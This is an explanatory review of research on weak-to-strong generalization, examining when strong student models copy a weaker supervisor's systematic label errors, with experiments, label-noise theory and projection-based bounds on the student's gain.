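# Systematic, easily learned supervisor errors that confidence- and loss-based checks miss

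## What makes a supervisor's error systematic and easy to learn?

Most machine learning models learn from examples, such as photographs or exam answers, that a person or program has labelled. Some of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a model with enough data can usually average them out and still learn the task. But if the errors follow a rule, such as giving long answers too much credit, the model may learn that rule along with the task, and the usual ways of cleaning a dataset may not remove the bad labels. The problem is worst when the labeller is less capable than the model, because then nobody is well placed to check the labels.

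### The weak-to-strong setting

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned with people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model to stand in for the human supervisor and a much larger one to stand in for the superhuman model.

The experiment takes three training runs. Researchers first train the small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for some task. The supervisor then labels new examples, sometimes incorrectly, and the researchers train the large model, the strong student, on these weak labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it could have done. This last run is possible only in the laboratory, where researchers have the true labels and use them to measure performance.

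A large student model might outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a good deal about the task from earlier training, so the weak labels only have to indicate what it should do. But the student may instead imitate the supervisor, mistakes included, because its training objective rewards matching the supervisor's labels.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

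The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as true ones. In one of their smaller tests, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, as the supervisor. It classified 56.6% of a set of photographs correctly. The student, a simple classifier on top of a more modern network, reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true ones, so PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 0.58. A stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones, a PGR of only 0.42. The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because it had more room to improve and achieved a smaller share of that improvement.

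Similar-looking percentages in other papers can measure something else. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures "recovery" from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's. In one comparison, the supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 65.1%, the student trained on unfiltered weak labels 69.3%, and the ceiling is 73.8%. The recovery for this run is 48%, while its PGR is 0.85.

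### Two supervisors, 200 errors each

Neither accuracy nor PGR shows what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and gets 200 of the marks wrong. Half of the answers are actually correct, 400 are long, and half of the long ones are correct.

A supervisor that marks 1,000 answers with 80% accuracy makes 200 errors. It might err at random, with a one-in-five chance of marking any answer wrongly, whatever the answer looks like. Or it might judge every short answer properly and mark every long answer correct, including 200 that are incorrect.

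Suppose a student could learn either of two rules. The true rule passes an answer if it is correct, and the length rule passes an answer if it is correct or long. With the random supervisor, the true rule matches about 800 of the 1,000 labels and the length rule about 680. With the long-answer supervisor, the true rule again matches 800, but the length rule matches all 1,000. A student that fits its labels as closely as it can should therefore learn the true rule from the random supervisor but copy the long-answer supervisor's mistake. Real students don't always fit their labels that closely, so experiments are needed to find out what they learn in practice.

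### Kinds of label noise

Statisticians had terms for this difference before the weak-to-strong experiments. Here *x* is the input, *y* is its true label and *ỹ* is the supervisor's label.

The simplest kind is uniform noise. Every label has the same probability ε of being wrong:

$$P(\tilde{y} \neq y) = \varepsilon$$

With more than two classes, the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this model to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, and explains why it is fairly harmless for two-class problems. If a rule has true error rate *R*, it disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

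$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)R$$

As long as ε is below 1/2, a lower true error always means less disagreement. Noise of this kind makes every rule look worse, but on average it leaves their order unchanged. (With ε = 0.2, the length rule's true error of 0.2 becomes a disagreement of 0.32, which is where the 680 matches came from.)

Class-conditional noise lets the error rate depend on the true class:

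$$P(\tilde{y} \mid y)$$

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example that people are more likely to mislabel a dog as a cat than as a fish. In this example, though, every dog is equally likely to be mislabeled.

Instance-dependent noise drops that restriction:

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)$$

In the third kind of label noise, the risk of a wrong label depends on the particular input. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives the example of a blurred image, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp version of the same image. The two simpler kinds are special cases in which the input makes no difference.

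The long-answer supervisor's errors look less serious when described only by class-conditional rates. It passes 200 of the 500 incorrect answers, a rate of 0.4, and never fails a correct one. Theorists usually require only that the two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.4. But the supervisor passes all of the long incorrect answers and none of the short ones, so the average rate of 0.4 is wrong for both groups.

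Much of the theory of instance-dependent noise assumes that the chance of a wrong label stays below 1/2 for every input, and a rate of 1 also breaks this assumption. When the assumption holds, a majority vote over many independent labels for the same input can recover the correct one. When the rate is above 1/2, more labels make the wrong answer look more certain. Diochnos points out that a trained model used for labelling may be biased on some part of the data and wrong there more than half the time. Im and Grigas proved more generally that if the noise can depend on both the input and the class, then in the worst case no method that sees only noisy labels can remove an error proportional to the noise rate. They concluded that a learner needs some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Their proof covers noise milder than the long-answer supervisor's.

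### From noisy labels to weak supervisors

Song and colleagues found that most existing methods dealt with label noise that does not depend on the input, and that instance-dependent noise had received less study because it is hard to model. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test of whether noise is class-conditional, meaning that it depends only on the true class, and concluded that the noise in real-world data is unlikely to be.

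In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs with known true classes. Individual workers got about 18% of the labels wrong with ten classes and about 40% with a hundred. The errors were far from uniform. Workers swapped "snake" and "worm" for each other in about a fifth of cases, and most classes had only a few popular wrong labels. For "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the most common human label was wrong, so the error rate for those classes must be above 1/2. These were ordinary people labelling ordinary, if very small, pictures, so it is hard to treat such error rates as only a theoretical worst case.

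*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports that when language models label data, their errors also concentrate on a few plausible alternatives instead of spreading evenly. Even so, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes much of the machine learning literature as treating label noise as homogeneous or purely random.

Burns and colleagues described their weak supervisors' errors as instance-dependent and therefore much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They also warned that if weak labels contain "systematic errors that are easy to learn", the student could learn to imitate them. They suggested this might happen, for example, when a supervisor does well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. For human supervisors, other candidates include the idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots listed in *Cognitive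 Science*, a page in the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Confident, input-dependent and simple

Here, a systematic error is a wrong label that one could predict from the input because the supervisor follows a mistaken rule, while a random error can't be predicted that way. Measurement scientists use the terms similarly. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" in repeated measurements. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples from labelling: a model that always gives higher scores than human annotators do, or one that consistently misclassifies certain topics.

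Usage varies across the literature. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reserves "systematic" for errors that come from ambiguity in the task, and calls errors that come from the annotator "random". By that definition, the long-answer supervisor's mistakes would count as random. Diochnos classifies instance-dependent noise as "noisy at random", whereas an earlier, influential taxonomy classifies it as "noisy not at random".

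The errors that cause the most trouble have three properties at once. The supervisor is confident in them, they depend on the input, and the rule behind them is simple for the student. It is easy to run these together, but an error can have any one of them alone:

- **Confident only.** A marker knows every answer and is sure of every verdict, but hits the wrong key one time in five. The slips have nothing to do with the answers, so there is nothing in them for a student to learn.
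- **Input-dependent only.** An annotator guesses at blurred photographs, and knows that these are guesses. Anyone can predict where the errors will be, but not which wrong label each photograph will get. The noise is instance-dependent, yet the individual wrong labels are still random errors.
- **Simple only.** A program cannot tell good answers from bad, and marks everything correct with a stated probability of 51%. No rule is easier to copy. But the program is barely confident, and whether it errs depends only on the true class.

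Errors can also have two of the three properties without the third. A marker who uses the answer key to a different edition of the exam is confident and makes mistakes that depend on the question, but the mistakes are not simple. One wrong answer doesn't help predict the next, so a student can memorise these errors but will not carry them over to new questions. A marker who leans only slightly towards long answers, and reports only that slight preference, makes errors that are input-dependent and simple but not confident. The long-answer supervisor has all three properties, provided that it is as sure of its marks on long answers as on short ones. It should be, since nothing in its rule would lead it to doubt them.

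Simplicity is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on who is learning. Length is about as simple as a feature gets for a language model. A bias towards a certain style of chess opening might be obvious to a model that plays chess and invisible to one that doesn't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this dependence precise for linear students under squared error. Such a student learns only the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In the paper's small example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what it can represent, and 6 when it doesn't. These numbers don't transfer to large language models, which aren't linear students. Whether an error is easy to learn should still depend on the student, though, so any claim that it is needs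 to specify which student.

Without true answers, engineers have to rely on indirect signs to find bad labels, and three checks are common. A confidence check keeps the weak labels that the supervisor gives a high probability. An agreement check keeps those on which repeated samples, different prompts or several models agree. A small-loss check keeps those that the model in training fits with little loss, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit. Uzunoğlu and colleagues observe that scores based on a model's outputs, including confidence and agreement, are often high for confident errors and low for correct answers the supervisor was unsure about.

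## Do strong students copy systematic errors?

Strong students copy some of their supervisors' systematic errors, but usually far from all of them. A supervisor that is itself a trained model gives the same label to the same input every time, so a student with unlimited data could in principle learn to predict all of its labels, including the mistakes, and end with a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues found that their students usually fell far short of copying every error, and that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. But when the researchers made the errors trivially easy to predict, the students' advantage over their supervisors almost disappeared.

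All the language models in these experiments came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The experiments used three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 standard language datasets, finding the best next move in chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

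Students trained on weak labels almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. In chess, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

A student can have a low PGR because it copied its supervisor's errors or because it learned the task badly. For more direct evidence of copying, the researchers compared students' answers with their supervisors' over the course of training.

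### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In reward modelling, each student trained for one epoch, a single pass through its data. Accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout the epoch when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular training examples after seeing them many times. These students saw each example once, so they could learn only patterns in the supervisor's answers, which carry over to new questions. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun (2025), describes a similar course in a mathematical model of two small image networks. With plentiful data, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training, but too much further training can undo the gain.

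To estimate how much the copying hurt performance, Burns and colleagues stopped each training run where accuracy on the true test labels was highest. This improved PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. They call this cheating, because a real overseer wouldn't have the true labels. An overseer could instead stop when the student best matches some held-out weak labels, but on the language tasks this did 10 points worse than cheating. The weak labels were therefore a poor guide to when to stop, which makes sense if the student is learning the supervisor's errors, because learning them improves the match.

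These figures probably overstate the drop in accuracy a little. As the researchers acknowledge, choosing the best point on a noisy accuracy curve makes that point look better than it is. Noise could explain a fair part of a 5-point gain, but it is a less convincing explanation for a 15-point gain, especially as the size of the drop depended on the gap between student and supervisor.

### Agreement with the supervisor

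A second measure is student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the two must share some errors. For example, suppose a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right and its student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so at least 10 must be wrong, which means the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's 30 errors.

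Burns and colleagues found that students given plain training on weak labels agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, often noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy. This held for all three kinds of task and every model size.

But a student can share its supervisor's errors without copying them, because some questions are hard or misleading and the student might have got them wrong under any supervisor. A later study by Goel and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer to separating copied errors from these. They paired four open supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three student models of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the same language tasks. For each pair, they also trained a copy of the student on true labels. They then examined the test questions that this copy answered correctly and the supervisor got wrong.

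The weakly supervised students answered 71.9% of those questions correctly. On the remaining 28%, they made errors that training on true labels would have avoided, and their answers matched the supervisors' because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. This 28% is perhaps the best available estimate of how much students copy, but it may be too high, because the students were right only 75.1% of the time on average before any training. Some of the 28% may be mistakes that they started with and that the weak labels failed to correct.

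Students also learned useful information from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy trained on true labels got wrong, the weakly supervised students were right 42.2% of the time. Overall, the supervisors averaged 79.2%, the weakly supervised students 82.5% and the copies trained on true labels 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46. A student that ignored its supervisor would avoid the supervisor's errors but also lose the useful information.

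Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each supervisor's mistakes were to the student's before weak-to-strong training, adjusting for the accuracy of both models. The more similar the mistakes, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for it. They say the result doesn't establish a cause. Still, a student is unlikely to correct a supervisor's error that it would have made anyway.

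### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modelling, even though larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. On the language tasks, the trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when the researchers looked at predicted probabilities instead of only final answers. This is an example of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at the task they are trained on, but it was mostly welcome here because the task was to imitate a supervisor that made mistakes.

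They suggest the trend arises because large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning. They cite earlier work in which models were surprisingly bad at reproducing other models' predictions, even with enough capacity to do so. The trend may also arise partly because a larger model is usually more accurate to begin with, so it starts out sharing fewer of the supervisor's errors and has more of them to learn.

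The chess results show that low agreement does not always mean success. A chess position has many bad moves, so a student can avoid its supervisor's mistake and make a different one. Agreement fell as students got larger, but PGR fell too. Some of the large students with very weak supervisors even did worse than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had reduced their skill.

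It isn't clear how far the inverse scaling extends. According to a Bayesian analysis on the Alignment Forum, a strong enough student with a weak enough supervisor must at some point learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues expected future models to be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models. The trend also comes from students trained briefly on one sort of error, the sort that small language models make.

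### Trying to stop the copying

The researchers tried several standard ways to make students fit their labels less closely, which might reduce copying, but none gave a clear improvement. They tried stronger weight decay and dropout, which both discourage a network from relying on finely tuned weights; LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to small changes in each layer; and a loss function designed for noisy labels. They also added random noise to the weak labels, which made students worse at reproducing the labels, especially early in training, but no more accurate in the end. They did not tune these methods thoroughly, so better versions might work.

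A student that gives its supervisor's wrong answer may still contain the information needed to give the right one. On a group of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations rather than its answers. A probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original large model. After the large model had trained on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels can therefore make the correct information easier to read, but the probe needed true labels to find it.

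The method that worked best on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on the student's own current answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(w, p) + \alpha\,H(r, p)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to "yes" on a question, and *w* is the supervisor's probability. The student's own rounded answer, *r*, is 1 if *p* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. *H* is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from its target, with the target written first. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target:

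$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,r$$

Suppose the right answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The student currently gives "yes" 0.3, which rounds to 0. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.8. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.4, so the student can stay on the "no" side. With α at 0.75, the target falls to 0.2.

Confident errors are harder to resist. If the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the student leans towards "no", the target with α at 0.5 is exactly 0.5, which favours neither answer. The loss can also strengthen an error. If the student already leans the wrong way, at 0.6, its answer rounds to 1, and with the supervisor at 0.8 the target becomes 0.9. The student then learns the error with more confidence than the supervisor had. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort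 of failure in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model becomes confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so it helps only when the student's existing inclination is better than the label.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student begins by learning from the supervisor alone. The researchers also reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the student's answers round to "yes". This uses the fact that the two answers are equally common in these datasets. Adjusting the threshold this way usually made little difference, but it helped a lot in a few settings.

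With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on. The drop in accuracy late in training also shrank. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training based on true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

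For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also had little effect or did harm when student and supervisor were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. Similar confidence losses gave bad results when one answer was much more common than the other. The best method also differed by setting. In chess it was bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. In reward modelling it was extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, from a very low starting point.

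### Changing the errors but not the accuracy

In the experiments so far, the supervisors made whatever errors small language models make. To test whether the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which they changed the errors but kept the number of them fixed.

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a collection of science questions, with each question represented by internal features from a medium-sized language model. Both supervisors and students were linear probes on these features. A weak supervisor could use only the first *k* features, while a stronger student could use those and more, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

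These students barely improved on their supervisors. Their agreement with the supervisors was well above the supervisors' accuracy but below 100%, probably because of limited data and mild regularisation. This fits Li and Cai's result that linear students inherit the errors they can represent, since these students could represent all of their supervisors' errors.

Next, the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. Finally, the researchers combined both kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. Students with access to all the features recovered only to roughly that supervisor's accuracy before the flips. These students had averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

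The second set of experiments used full fine-tuning on the language tasks. For each dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with exactly the same error rate as a real weak supervisor:

- the weak supervisor's own labels;
- true labels, flipped at random;
- true labels, flipped on the longest prompts;
- true labels, flipped on the shortest prompts;
- true labels, flipped where a strong model trained on the truth was least confident;
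- true labels, flipped where that model was most confidently correct.

PGR varied widely between these sets. The researchers also tracked agreement during training on three of the datasets. With the weak supervisor's own labels, the student often learned the real task first and then the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss made the second phase less pronounced. The student learned the errors much faster when they were on the longest prompts. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

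Flipping the labels of long prompts changed "yes" to "no" and "no" to "yes", whereas the long-answer supervisor errs in only one direction. To fit the flipped labels, a student has to learn the real task and also learn to reverse its answer when the prompt is long. The students learned this quickly, which suggests that they would learn the supervisor's simpler error even more easily.

The third experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked for the student's opinion. The student could now read the verdict instead of having to predict it. With plain training, average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046 ± 0.108, from about 0.8. The spread in the second figure is wide because the confidence loss still worked fairly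 well on several tasks.

This situation is more extreme than learning a supervisor's errors from examples, because every prompt contained the verdict. The student could keep copying on new questions without having learned when the supervisor tends to be wrong. The experiment is best read as a limiting case, showing that plain training produces almost pure imitation when imitation is as easy as possible.

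Together these tests are strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine what a student learns. They are much weaker evidence about how easy natural errors are to copy. Burns and colleagues designed the patterns themselves, and a pattern such as "the longest prompts" is simple. In the comparison of label sets, only the weak supervisor's own labels contained errors that nobody designed. Students learned those later than the prompt-length errors, so they seem to have been harder to copy. But none of the supervisors in these experiments was a person, and a person's mistakes could be easier or harder to copy than a small language model's.

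The researchers also trained models only on easy examples, with true labels, to test how far skill on easy examples carries over to hard ones. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. These models were trained without any labels for hard puzzles, and a supervisor that labels those puzzles wrongly could do more damage than one that leaves them out.

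### A replication with open models

OpenAI has not released the models that Burns and colleagues used, so other researchers could not repeat their experiments directly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). It used 25 datasets, most of them from the original study, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Every model was almost perfect on four of the datasets, so there was nothing to measure there. PGR was above 0 on all of the other 21.

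The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were small and uneven, and neither of EleutherAI's two statistical tests reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.135 and 0.079). This is consistent with the original results. Burns and colleagues saw large gains with much larger students, but little effect in the range where EleutherAI estimates that a student and supervisor of these sizes fall.

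They tried other ways to get students to rely more on what they had already learned. They let a trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They also tried two more loss functions and fitted probes to the student's activations. They used the probes to make predictions, replace labels or drop suspicious ones. None of these methods gave a consistent gain, and most of the probe methods did worse than plain training. They think plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, there would be little copying left to prevent at this scale. However, they didn't report how often students agreed with the supervisor's errors, so the replication confirms that students outperform their supervisors but doesn't show how much they copy.

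Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concluded that even if a student happens to generalise correctly, someone has to verify this using labels more reliable than the ones the student trained on.

### Other tests at equal error rates

Several studies since 2025 have compared structured and random errors at similar error rates, mostly outside the weak-to-strong setting. Structured errors generally did more damage, with one exception.

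*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes small models that learned addition on short sums and then trained on their own answers to longer and longer ones. At the 19-digit stage, the researchers randomly corrupted a share of the labels. The models still performed well with up to 80% of the training data corrupted. But models trained on their own answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. The supervisor here is an earlier version of the student, so the student can certainly reproduce its errors.

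Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a model that chooses between named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With clean labels, it was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. That is nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost when 40% of the labels were replaced at random.

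Each of these conditions had only one run, and the researchers used the test data to help pick the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. These errors are also milder than the long-answer supervisor's, because they depend only on the right answer, and for each option the correct label is still by far the most common. A model with enough data should be able to learn the correct labels despite such errors, but this one, with 2,818 training examples, did not do so completely.

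The largest differences come from medical images. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and their captions, to label images for much smaller student networks. They made comparison sets by randomly flipping experts' labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. Both groups of students also trained on between 10 and 1,000 images with clean expert labels. The table gives the range of AUROC across these amounts of clean data.

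| Images | Wrong labels | Students of BiomedCLIP | Students with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer or not | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 8 diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

On the tissue images, random errors in more than a quarter of the labels did little harm, but BiomedCLIP's errors limited its students to roughly its own accuracy (an AUROC of about 0.84). They did harm even when the student also had many clean labels. A student trained on 5,000 expert labels alone reached 0.970, and adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered that to 0.874.

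For the chest X-rays the order is reversed, and random errors do more harm than BiomedCLIP's errors at the same rate, because most of the conditions are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 X-rays show a condition. Randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 of those 20 correctly labelled and adds about 277 false positives, so nearly all the positive labels are wrong. BiomedCLIP labelled the images only as normal or abnormal. Those labels are crude, but abnormal X-rays show each condition more often than normal ones do, so the students could still learn something from them.

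The same X-rays also provide one of the clearest cases of a copied error. One of the 15 labels is "No Finding", meaning that the X-ray shows nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP's abnormality score for every label, including this one, for which a higher score should have made the label less likely. Students trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels learned this reversed pattern, and their AUROC on "No Finding" was 0.284, far below the 0.5 of random guessing.

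Larger students also copied these errors. On the tissue images, the researchers tried six networks, the largest with eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. All six scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when BiomedCLIP's labels dominated the training data. This differs from the inverse scaling in GPT-4 models, probably because larger GPT-4 models start with more relevant knowledge than smaller ones, whereas almost all of these networks had previously trained only on ordinary photographs. The larger networks therefore had little more basis than the smaller ones for rejecting a label on a tissue sample. What a student has already learned about the task probably protects it, and size helps only as far as it adds to that learning.

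A student with relevant knowledge can still lose its advantage over its supervisor. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. Because cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, such a supervisor may mislabel a cow on sand. They proved, for a simplified linear model, that the student still outperforms the supervisor if it has enough data and the unusual cases are equally common in both models' training sets. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks and can disappear, however many labels the supervisor provides. Experiments with real image classifiers supported this.

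The proposed remedy, like the confidence loss, depends on the student being right where it is confident. After training on the weak labels, the student trains again on only the examples where it is most confident. Over ten pairs of models and several image benchmarks, this gave consistent improvements when the shares of unusual cases were far apart.

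## What decides which errors a student takes over?

Students can take over one kind of error almost completely and ignore another, even when both occur at the same rate. For a simple kind of student, one can calculate exactly how much of an error it takes over.

### The part of an error that a student can represent

Suppose a supervisor gives each input a numerical score. Write $f^*$ for the true scores and $e$ for the supervisor's errors, so that the weak labels are

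$$g = f^* + e$$

The student has some set of functions to choose from, and picks the one with the smallest average squared difference from the weak labels. The calculation assumes that:

- the set is linear, meaning that adding or scaling functions in it always gives another function in it;
- the set contains the truth, $f^*$;
- the student has unlimited weak labels and fits them as closely as the set allows.

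Mathematicians call this closest fit a projection and write it as $P$. Projecting a function that is already in the set leaves it unchanged, so the student learns

$$Pg = f^* + Pe$$

The student's remaining error is $Pe$, the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The rest, $e - Pe$, is at right angles to the set, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

$$\|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|e - Pe\|^2$$

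Each term is an average squared value. The left side is the supervisor's error and the first term on the right is the student's error, so the student's gain over its supervisor is $\|e - Pe\|^2$. This gain equals the student's misfit, the average squared difference between its predictions and the weak labels, because $g - Pg = e - Pe$.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of exam answer. The student's marks can only consist of a base mark, a fixed adjustment for quality and a fixed adjustment for length.

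| Answer | True mark | Supervisor's mark | Student's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Good, short | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Poor, long | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor, short | 3 | 4 | 2 |

On average, this supervisor gives long answers one mark too many and short answers one too few. It also exaggerates the difference between good and poor long answers, and gives good and poor short answers the same mark. Its average squared error is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The student's error is 1 and its misfit is 4. The student kept all of the length bias but dropped the uneven judgement of quality, because it has to adjust for quality in the same way for long and short answers.

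Now take a supervisor whose only fault is to give long answers two marks too many and short answers two too few. Its error is 4, so it is more accurate than the first supervisor. But the student can represent all of this error, so it fits the supervisor's labels perfectly and its error is also 4, with no gain and no misfit. This student is less accurate than the first supervisor's student, even though its supervisor is more accurate.

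Li and Cai also work out the case where the student can't fully represent the truth. Let $A$ be the error the student would have after training on true labels. After training on weak labels, its error is $A + \|Pe\|^2$ and its gain is $\|e - Pe\|^2 - A$. The student errors of 3 and 6 in their small example fit this formula, with an $A$ of 2 and an inherited part, $\|Pe\|^2$, of 1 or 4.

Li and Cai prove that giving the most accurate supervisors the most weight can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the student's error above *A*. Weighting by accuracy can nearly discard a supervisor whose errors are large but of a kind that the student would have ignored. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. All their experiments use synthetic data,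 and they leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice.

### Misfit and gain

The link between misfit and gain goes back to Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved it for a wider class of students, whose possible functions form a convex set: any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This covers the common practice of training only the last layer of a network. If the set contains the truth and the student minimises squared error, then

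$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. To see why, picture a triangle with corners at the truth, the weak labels and the student. The student is the point in the set closest to the labels, so moving from there towards the truth can't bring it any closer to them. The angle at the student's corner must therefore be at least 90 degrees, which makes the square of the opposite side (the supervisor's error) at least the sum of the other two squares.

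A second theorem covers the case where the truth may lie slightly outside the set and the student has a finite number of labels. The result then holds up to error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows.

In simulations with 100 artificial tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also tested models that predict properties of molecules, with a 12-layer network as the student and much smaller two-layer networks as supervisors. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they predicted each student's error by subtracting its misfit from its supervisor's error. Of the eight students, the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. But all eight had larger errors than predicted, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of 1.07 to 1.24, so misfit overestimated their gains.

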